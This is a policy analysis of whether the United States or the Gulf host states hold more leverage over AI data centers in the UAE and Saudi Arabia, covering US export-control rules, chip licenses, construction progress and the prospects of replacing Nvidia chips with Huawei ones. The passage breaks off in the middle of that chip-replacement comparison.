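# Who Has Leverage over AI Data Centers in the Gulf: the United States or the Host Countries?

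## What has been built in the Gulf, and who supplies each part?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). American companies design nearly all of the advanced chips that go into them, and the US government decides which of those chips may be exported to the Gulf. The two Gulf governments control the land, the electricity and the local law. Leverage here means the ability to win a concession by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. The US government could withhold the chips, and the host state (the country where a data center stands) could withhold the site.

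Each side's leverage depends partly on what has been built. A threat to seize a data center carries little weight while the building is still a concrete shell, and so does a threat to stop chips that have already arrived. As of late 2026, far more computing capacity has been announced in the Gulf than installed.

These data centers sell compute, the processing capacity that specialized chips provide for AI models. AI companies use it for training and inference. Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of text or other data through the chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. For practical purposes the weights are the model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Inference is running the finished model for users, such as when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Some of the biggest operators of compute are hyperscalers, companies such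 as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud data centers around the world.

### The layers of a data center

A data center needs land, electricity, cooling and a building. The building holds chips connected by a network, and operating software divides the work among them. AI models run on this system, and customers pay to use the models.

The best-documented case in the Gulf is Stargate UAE, a cluster near Abu Dhabi that is planned to draw up to 1 gigawatt (GW) of electricity, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. Nvidia supplies the chips, in its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the network and security equipment. G42 also pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Epoch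 AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which tracks the site through satellite images and company disclosures, estimates that G42 probably owns the chips too, with OpenAI as their user.

The site depends on state-backed companies for power. The utility Taqa and the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) are building a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centers, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

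| Layer | Who supplies it at Stargate UAE | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Abu Dhabi | The host government |
| Electricity | State-backed companies such as EWEC and Taqa | The host government |
| Building and cooling | G42, through its subsidiary Khazna | G42 or the host government |
| Chips | Nvidia; G42 is the likely owner after delivery | Washington or Nvidia, before delivery |
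| Network | Cisco inside the building; cable operators outside it | Washington or Cisco for new equipment and support; the host government for cables on its soil |
| Operating software | Mostly American companies, including Oracle | Those companies, or Washington through them |
| AI models | OpenAI | OpenAI, or Washington through it |
| Customers | Emirati agencies and businesses, and users across the region | The customers themselves |

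The lower layers are local and the upper ones American, with the chips in between. Washington can block the chips until they ship, but afterwards they sit in an Emirati building, probably as Emirati property. Electricity, by contrast, has to keep coming from the host for as long as the machines run.

Some suppliers keep remote access to equipment after installing it, and the UAE government treats that as a security matter. Its head of cybersecurity, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said in November 2026 that protection must cover the substations, cable routes, subsea links and "every vendor with remote access to its systems" (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026).

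### The companies

G42 is a company with close ties to the Emirati state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the American private equity firm Silver Lake all hold stakes, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). It would be odd to treat G42 and the Emirati government as separate parties in a dispute with Washington.

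Three other Abu Dhabi companies that come up often all have ties to G42. Khazna builds and runs data centers, and had 30 in operation in August 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Core42 is G42's cloud-computing subsidiary. EnterpriseAM reported in October 2026 that Core42 is expanding a site in New York State from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis, which puts some Emirati-run compute under American jurisdiction. MGX is an investment company that G42 and Mubadala set up in 2024, and it holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*.

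Saudi Arabia has put most of its effort into a single company, Humain. It launched in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. On November 1, 2026, the oil company Saudi Aramco took a 49% stake and the fund kept 51%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

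Nvidia is the most important American supplier. AMD and Qualcomm sell competing chips, but those need the same US approvals, and EnterpriseAM notes that no rival yet matches Nvidia's current generation for training. Microsoft is both an investor and an operator. In 2024 it agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 under a deal that included security assurances. G42 had already begun removing Chinese hardware and selling Chinese investments under American pressure, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to the end of 2029, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026). Amazon and Google also run cloud infrastructure there.

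### What the United States and the UAE agreed in May 2025

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, and the two governments announced a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Much of what people repeat about the deal comes from anonymous sources who described a draft, so the published terms should be kept separate from the reported ones.

The published terms come from two American statements. One of them, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes a 10-square-mile campus with 5 GW of capacity, starting with 1 GW. G42 builds the campus, and American companies operate the data centers, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The compute is for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and the two governments promised to work together to check who the customers are.

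In the second statement, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE commits to "invest in, build, or finance" data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. It also promises to align its national security regulations further with American ones, including protections against the diversion of US technology. The White House tied these commitments to an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Neither statement sets a schedule or a penalty for the matching investment. If the UAE honors that commitment, though, it cannot expand the Gulf campus without backing at least equal growth in the United States.

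Neither statement mentions chip numbers. KSL pointed out at the time that they did not even mention wider access to chips, which the UAE had wanted for years.

Reuters, in the Malay Mail report, cited two anonymous sources on a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 20% of them, or 100,000 a year, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest. For every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. This is stricter than the published clause, under which financing a facility would be enough. Two days earlier, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025), a Bloomberg report, had given the same annual figure and the same 20% share. The match makes the figures somewhat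 more credible, but both reports describe a text still under negotiation, and one of the Reuters sources said opposition to it was growing inside the US government.

The approvals that followed were smaller. The Commerce Department issued licenses for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips after the UAE committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States, according to TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg. Later in 2025, Washington allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, EnterpriseAM reported.

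A rough conversion shows how these figures relate to the buildings. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, a figure given in Merit Street Media's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. On that basis:

- 35,000 chips need about 68 MW.
- 100,000 chips, G42's reported yearly share, need about 195 MW, almost exactly the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.
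- 500,000 chips need about 970 MW, so the whole reported quota would fill the 5 GW campus in a little over five years.

Newer chips draw more power each, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Still, the reported quota fits the announced campus well, which makes it a more believable account of what the negotiators intended. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 would fill only about a third of the first 200 MW.

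### The Saudi agreements

Saudi plans rest more on company contracts than on one flagship campus. During the same trip, the White House announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States (*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment*, 2025). Nvidia announced at the same time that it would supply Humain with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, beginning with 18,000, for up to 500 MW of capacity (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). AMD and Cisco have a venture with Humain for up to 1 GW by 2030.

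Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a memorandum on AI about six months after the Emirati framework. By late 2026, Saudi Arabia had narrower access to US chips than the UAE did. According to EnterpriseAM, Saudi Arabia's Humain buys chips under a license that Washington can revoke, and the July 2026 rule that eased chip exports to the UAE does not mention Saudi Arabia.

### Why both sides wanted this

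Soliman (2026) argues in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* that Gulf governments expect oil to bring them less money and influence in the coming decades, and see compute as a second thing the world will need from them. Washington gets Gulf capital and energy while both are scarce, and ties the region to American technology before China can offer an alternative. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, described this as a race to build a "partner ecosystem". Hawkins and colleagues quoted his remark alongside China hawks' worry that Beijing would gain access to the chips through the UAE.

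### What is running in the UAE

The Middle East as a whole has about 1 GW of data center capacity in operation, 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW planned, according to figures from the property firm JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. The figures include both ordinary and AI data centers. The UAE's data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to The National, which works out to an average draw of about 340 MW. Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much at its full 1 GW.

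Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the UAE-US AI Campus, which is planned to reach 5 GW. OpenAI announced the cluster in May 2025 in *Introducing Stargate UAE* and expected 200 MW to go live in 2026. In December 2025, Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, narrowed that to the third quarter, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

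A Khazna executive told Khaleej Times in August 2026 that the company had enclosed two buildings of 100 MW each within about a year of the announcement. Installation was under way inside them, the executive said, and Khazna would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. The first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May. On November 23, after the third quarter had passed, Epoch AI still listed 0 MW in operation and estimated 200 MW for December. That estimate deserves some caution because Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025, and the group based the estimate partly on the progress of a similar data center in Ajman, another of the emirates, which ran more than a year late.

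The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts the first capacity at 500 MW in 2026, while OpenAI, Khazna and Epoch AI all give 200 MW. Two 100 MW buildings cannot hold more than that, so the embassy's figure is probably a mistake or counts something else.

Less is known about the other 800 MW of Stargate UAE. Epoch AI saw no clear sign of further buildings in its last image, and its median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028.

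The remaining 4 GW of the campus are still only planned. After Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in March 2026, Emirati officials began considering spreading the later phases over several sites, some of them underground, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

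In late November, the largest American-Emirati project had no confirmed compute in operation. This favors Washington for now, because G42 has paid for buildings that are worth little without chips, and most of the chips have yet to arrive. The balance of leverage could be quite different in 2028, with a gigawatt of installed machines and American customers depending on them.

### What is running in Saudi Arabia

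Humain has working systems from more than one American chipmaker. By September 2026 its cloud service was running government and business workloads on Nvidia's B300 systems, and a separate cluster of AMD chips with Cisco networking was live, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. Adobe had agreed to move some of its AI work onto Humain machines with Qualcomm chips. Amazon's first cloud region in Saudi Arabia was on track to open by the end of 2026, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026).

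These installations are small compared with the plans. The National put Humain's October 2026 order with Nvidia at 84 MW and about 27,000 chips. The first 14 MW, some 6,000 chips, was to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026. The other 70 MW should follow from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. Of that 70 MW, 50 MW is for an American client the companies have not named.

The main construction site is at Oxagon, the industrial zone of the Neom development on the Red Sea. Work began there around September 2026 on an initial 100 MW of a 360 MW first phase, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). DataVolt, a digital-infrastructure firm, will own and operate the site. The Dutch cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for half of the initial 100 MW, with capacity arriving in stages from the last quarter of 2027.

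The Saudi state is meanwhile funding power infrastructure ahead of chips. In November 2026, the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to finance chips for about 25 MW of capacity, along with substations and grid connections that could eventually serve up to 1 GW, Arab News reported. Saudi Arabia can build the power infrastructure at its own pace, but getting the chips depends on suppliers and US government approval.

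Everything beyond this is a target. Humain wants 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Its 2027 target, which EnterpriseAM reported as 1.7 GW, is the hardest to reconcile with current construction, because the Nvidia order and the Neom buildings under construction add up to 184 MW at most.

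## Can Washington stop new chips from arriving?

Washington can stop legal shipments of advanced AI chips to the Gulf within days, without action by Congress. Most of the damage would take longer to appear, because chips already installed would keep running. A halt in 2027 would first hurt data centers that have no chips yet.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips in Taiwan, and a finished server can reach Abu Dhabi without passing through the United States. American export law still applies to it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

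The EAR apply to some foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule. Under Part 734 of the regulations, an item made abroad falls under US export law if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a foreign plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chips meet this test because engineers design them with American software and factories make them with American machines.

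BIS can require permission to ship any item that falls under the EAR. Whether it does depends on the item, the destination and the user. For advanced AI chips, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to the whole world in January 2025, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). It kept that worldwide reach when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

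Recent cases suggest that foreign manufacturers would obey US export controls. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for sending about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and software to China's Huawei without a license, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). After the November rule, TSMC and Samsung halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licenses, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. An order from Washington would therefore probably stop Gulf-bound chips from leaving the factory. Only a supplier that uses no American technology could ignore the order, and in practice that means a Chinese supplier.

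### What a license is worth

An export license is BIS's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient. BIS can refuse a license, attach conditions to it or delay the decision. Delay is the least visible option because nobody has to announce it. Until July 2026, American companies needed licenses for the chips in their planned Emirati data centers. The process could take months and often ran late, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

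The prospect of a license can also lead buyers to make concessions, such as the Emirati promise of matching investment in the United States. Another may be the security framework that G42 announced in February 2026, which includes cryptographic tracking of chips and checks on who uses them. Jacob Helberg, a State Department undersecretary, told a House committee that the framework could give American policymakers "total transparency" about who has access to G42's clusters, as Combs (2026) reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. G42 offered the framework voluntarily, but it had an obvious incentive to do so because its next chip shipment depends on Washington.

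A BIS license gives its holder little security. BIS's *Revocation or suspension of licenses* allows the agency to revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice, and to order a shipment already on its way to turn back or unload at a port. BIS (2011) amended the text to clarify that this power also covers sales that have become a foreign policy problem. G42 or Humain could therefore follow every condition of its license and still lose it because of a quarrel between governments.

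### From licenses to the July 2026 rule

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17, 2023, extended the license requirement for chips to countries in Group D:4, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS uses that group for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which made the requirement worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but the Gulf states still needed licenses under the 2023 rule.

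The approvals for G42 and Humain, up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each, followed in November 2025 and left the two companies level.

Then the Iran war changed the UAE's position. After lobbying against the war, the UAE joined it, carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to the Journal report. Emirati officials took the opportunity to ask the White House again for better export status, and pointed to India, which had gained such status after becoming a Major Defense Partner of the United States. The UAE received the better status on July 10, 2026. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's support for "Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign against Iran, and a renewed promise of matching investment. So the UAE's largest gain in chip access followed military help, at a time when it had no data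 center that it could usefully threaten to withhold.

### What the July rule allows

In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, BIS removed the UAE from Country Group D:4 and from D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns. It moved the country to Group A:5, which receives the most generous exemptions in the regulations. The UAE is an unusual member because it belongs to none of the four main international export control regimes, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out.

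The move alone would have freed chip exports to the whole country, since BIS was enforcing the license requirement only for countries in certain D groups. BIS prevented that by keeping the requirement specifically for the UAE. Anyone who sends advanced chips to the UAE, or transfers them from one user to another inside it, still needs a license unless the final recipient and all end users are approved entities. BIS names these in a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR:

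- **Emirati government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, with no expiry date.
- **G42 and Core42**, until April 6, 2027.
- **Eight American companies** and their subsidiaries, with no expiry date: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

BIS's approval of the government explicitly excludes state-owned corporations, as well as contractors and grantees of government agencies. This matters in Abu Dhabi, where the state owns much of the economy. Mubadala and the utility Taqa, for example, cannot import advanced chips under the ministry's approval. The American companies' approvals cover their subsidiaries, but the G42 entry names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. It does not list Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building the Abu Dhabi campus, so an exporter could not safely ship chips to Khazna as the final recipient without checking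 with BIS.

MGX is not on the list either. BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications involving the fund, but each sale still needs a license. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that this promise appears in the rule's introduction, not in its binding text.

Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list. The secretary of commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS has not specified what an applicant must submit, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026).

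G42's and Core42's approval runs for 270 days from July 10, 2026, and ends on April 6, 2027. The rule gives that end date, and BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* still listed it in late August. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* also gives the companies 270 days of approval, but some law-firm summaries are confusing about when it ends. Morgan Lewis writes that it expires "270 days after April 6, 2027", which would be January 1, 2028.

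The approval ends automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two companies have not become American by then, they must apply to stay on the list. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export-control experts said they had never seen such a condition.

The expiry could also affect OpenAI's cluster. G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, and the exemption requires the final recipient and every end user to be on the list. If G42 drops off the list but remains the recipient, new chips for the site will need a license even though OpenAI and Oracle are still approved. The companies might avoid this by making Oracle or OpenAI the recipient, as long as G42 is not an end user.

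### Did the rule remove all restrictions?

Squire Patton Boggs found that press reports had overstated how much the July rule changed. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, also called it "inaccurate" for critics to describe the rule as the end of restrictions on chips for the UAE, and argued that the country's new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

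Al Kaissi has the stronger legal argument. Every company that is not on the list still needs a license, and G42's exemption has an end date. Approved entities also remain subject to controls on who ultimately benefits. For instance, they still need a license to pass chips to a company headquartered in China, and the November 2026 rule added a license requirement for data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

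The critics have a stronger case about the rule's practical effects. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips for approved entities, which include G42 and the American companies behind the big announced projects. In a single month, G42 could legally import more than the 35,000 chips approved in November 2025, if Nvidia could deliver them and G42 had space for them. The list also doesn't require data centers to meet a security standard. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE's help against Iran "doesn't necessarily mean they've demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure".

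Washington gave up some leverage by letting approved entities receive chips without a license. Officials must now act to stop shipments that previously needed their approval. For G42 and Core42, the license requirement returns in April unless BIS decides otherwise.

The remaining requirement now has a firmer legal basis. In July, BIS was relying partly on a worldwide requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had otherwise stopped enforcing. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced the worldwide requirement with narrower ones, including one specifically for the UAE. The exception for approved entities remains, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

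### Saudi Arabia's narrower access

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the July rule, and Humain still depends on its revocable license. June Park, a political economist affiliated with Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that such access "may be ephemeral". She suggested several reasons why Washington treats Saudi Arabia differently from the UAE. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India shares, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement.

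The Saudi position is weaker mostly because Humain must keep asking Washington for permission. Its October 2026 order may already need another approval. The order covers about 27,000 chips for 84 MW, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip, while a GB300 needs about 1.9. Unless cooling explains the difference, some of the chips are probably newer and more powerful than the GB300. Washington set its limit at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, so an order of 27,000 more powerful chips could exceed it.

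BIS can also revoke a license by writing to its holder, whereas it would have to publish a rule to remove G42 from the UAE list in Supplement No. 8. American officials could therefore put pressure on Riyadh in private more easily than on Abu Dhabi.

### How fast Washington could act

| Action | Whom it would affect | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Let the approval expire | G42 and Core42 | April 6, 2027 |
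| Remove a name from Supplement No. 8 | Any approved entity | The day BIS issues the rule |
| Notify suppliers individually | Chosen suppliers and goods | The same day |
| Suspend or revoke a license | Humain and other license holders | Immediately, including goods in transit |
| Add a company to the Entity List | The named company | The day BIS issues the rule |

Individual notices are the fastest way to reach several suppliers at once. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can tell a company that its foreign-made goods fall under US law and need a license. An official can do this orally but must follow up in writing within two working days. The November 2026 rule gives BIS a similar power over chips that might serve Chinese customers through data centers abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

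The Entity List is the harshest of these measures. It names foreign companies that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, and BIS generally presumes it will refuse them licenses. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 entities, two of them in the UAE. Listing G42 would not currently cover its subsidiaries automatically. A September 2025 BIS rule would extend listings to companies at least 50% owned by a listed one, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until January 10, 2027.

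BIS issued its July rule on the UAE without asking for public comment, and it could withdraw the rule the same way. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the normal requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before they take effect. The exemption does not distinguish between loosening and tightening controls. The UAE rule took effect on July 10, four days before its official publication. The November rule, which mostly tightened controls, took effect three days after it was filed.

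The closest precedent for how BIS might use this authority in practice is from August 2025, when it ended the individual permissions that let a few foreign-owned chip factories in China receive American technology without a license. G42 now has a similar permission. BIS gave the companies 120 days to obtain licenses and said it would grant licenses to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. Applied to the Gulf, that policy would let a data center's owner replace broken chips but not expand the data center.

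### How soon a halt would hurt

If Washington halted new chip shipments, almost nothing would change for users on the first day, because the chips already installed would run the same models at the same speed. The halt would affect construction first. The 800 MW of Stargate UAE beyond its first phase would take roughly 410,000 GB300-class chips, and without them G42 would be paying for empty halls and an unused power supply. In Saudi Arabia, a license revoked in early 2027 could leave Humain with as little as a sixth of its October order, because the other 70 MW should only start arriving in the middle of that year.

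This damage would appear within a few months. Buyers can reduce it by importing chips early, and the April expiry gives G42 a reason to do so now. But G42 has few data halls ready for them, and chips in storage earn nothing and lose value as newer ones appear. A stockpile might supply the next phase or provide spares, but it could hardly cover five years of growth.

Wear on existing chips would take much longer to have an effect. Cloud companies commonly spread the cost of a server over about five or six years, and many chips work for longer. Some fail early, and the owner would need replacements. If G42 only lost its place on the approved list, it would need licenses for new AI chips and servers, but ordinary parts such as fans and pumps would mostly remain available. An Entity List designation would usually cover everything subject to the EAR, so small repairs could become a problem too.

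Falling behind competitors is a more serious danger than breakdowns. Suppose that one chip in twenty fails each year without replacement, while a rival elsewhere doubles its computing capacity every year. After two years the Gulf site would still have about 90% of its chips. Its capacity relative to the rival's would be down to about 23% of what it was at the start:

0.95² ÷ 2² ≈ 0.23

Both rates are assumptions, and the decline would be slower if the rival grew more slowly. Even if the rival grew by only 50% a year, the figure would be about 40%. In both cases, obsolescence lowers the figure far more than chip failures do.

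The effect of losing access to new chips depends on what the site is used for. Training the strongest models requires very large numbers of the newest chips, so a site cut off from them would probably drop out of that work within one to two years. It could keep running trained models for local users for much longer, though its costs would rise relative to those of newer data centers.

Halting chip shipments is therefore a strong threat only against a country that wants to expand its computing capacity, as the UAE clearly does for now.

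### What Congress can do

Before winning both houses of Congress in November 2026, Democrats promised to investigate whether Emirati investments in Trump family businesses influenced the chip approvals. They take control in January 2027. Investors including Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, agreed in January 2025 to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, according to the Journal. President Trump later reported $263 million in income from the sale. MGX also used a digital currency issued by World Liberty to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to a CNBC report in ChinaTechNews, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). When the July rule appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about it.

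At a House hearing in July, the Democratic representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty executives, and called the agreement one of the administration's most significant achievements. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The sequence of payments and approvals is suspicious, but it does not show that the payments led to the approvals. The UAE's part in the war could also explain the timing of the July rule.

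The Export Control Reform Act allows a congressional committee chair to obtain and publish export licensing records, which are normally confidential. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did this in November 2026 with records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies. His Democratic successor could do the same with records of Humain's licenses and G42's 2025 licenses. There may be much less to publish about the chips G42 has bought since July, because sales that need no license involve no application.

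Congress would have to pass a law to stop the chips, and President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Both parties have concerns about chip exports, but much of that concern is about China, and limits on a wartime ally could get less support. Soliman told EnterpriseAM that he finds a "full 180-degree reversal" hard to envision because American hyperscalers and the Gulf are now locked in to each other.

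Congress's influence will probably depend more on timing. G42's and Core42's approval expires about three months after the new Congress convenes. BIS has to make a new decision to extend it, and Democratic committee chairs can summon the officials responsible and demand an explanation. If BIS does nothing, then from April 7 the two companies will need a license for each new supply of chips.

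## Could the Gulf replace American chips?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia cannot replace American chips at the scale they plan, and probably won't be able to before 2030. China is the only supplier that could ignore an American refusal, and Chinese companies cannot yet make enough AI chips for their own customers. Chinese cloud services and AI models are easier to get, which weakens Washington's leverage over those parts of a data center but not over the chips.

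### Suppliers under the same law

AMD and Qualcomm have deals with Humain, and Cerebras, a California company, makes unusually large AI chips. Buying from them would reduce a Gulf company's dependence on Nvidia but not on Washington, because BIS controls advanced chips by technical class, regardless of brand.

Most chips designed outside the United States are subject to the same law, because their designers rely on manufacturers such as TSMC. Under the November 2026 rule, manufacturers anywhere need a license to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS recognizes the designer as "approved" or "authorized", according to Holland & Knight. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in two favored country groups can become authorized, which excludes Israeli firms. The UAE joined one of those groups, A:5, in July, so an Emirati designer would meet the location requirement, while a Saudi designer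 would not. Even if a designer were authorized, its finished chips would still face the usual license requirement for shipment to the Gulf.

Neither country is close to making advanced chips itself, though Saudi Arabia has started making computers. Lenovo, the Chinese computer company, showed its first Saudi-made laptop in Riyadh this year and plans to build servers there too, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«لينوفو» تكشف في «ليب 26» عن أول حاسوب محمول تصنعه في السعودية*. Those servers will still need imported processors.

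China's experience suggests how hard the next step would be. Beijing has put close to $100 billion into domestic chipmaking through a single state fund (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). Yet according to Epoch AI, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will probably fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area through 2030, because export controls keep the best chip-printing machines out of China. A Gulf factory would need the same machines.

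### What Huawei can make

Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative, and Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimates of its performance and output. The current flagship, the Ascend 950, performs 2 quadrillion calculations per second in FP4, a low-precision number format suited to running AI models. Nvidia's B300, the processor inside GB300 systems, performs 13.5 quadrillion, nearly seven times as many. In FP8, a more precise format, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

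Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip over Huawei to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia's new Rubin generation replaces the current one. Humain plans to install about 21,000 Rubin chips from mid-2027, subject to final agreements with Nvidia, according to The National. At that ratio, Humain would need nearly 370,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips to match them.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

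- 750,000 of the 950PR, which has slower memory and suits the first stage of inference, when the model reads a prompt.
- 430,000 of the older 910C.
- 320,000 of the 950DT, which has faster memory and is the closest equivalent to the B300.

Together these chips provide less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia will ship this year.

Huawei cannot make more AI chips mainly because it doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on two Chinese producers that are only starting to expand. If it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That figure is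 a little too pessimistic as a forecast because it leaves out chips like the 950PR that use ordinary memory.

Other Chinese chipmakers share these bottlenecks. Cambricon, the best known of them, set a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, but it also needs SMIC's factories and scarce memory, according to Tom's Hardware.

Huawei has very few AI chips left to export. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company could not satisfy demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He added that Huawei sends limited volumes to some countries with especially strong demand, but did not name them. A single customer, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to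 The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Huawei has also raised the chip's price by 60%.

### Replacing 35,000 GB300s

If Washington revoked Humain's license and the company tried to replace its 35,000 GB300s with Huawei Ascends, the number it would need would depend on what it used them for. The speed of training models and processing prompts depends mostly on how fast a chip calculates, while generating answers is more often limited by how fast the chip can read from memory.

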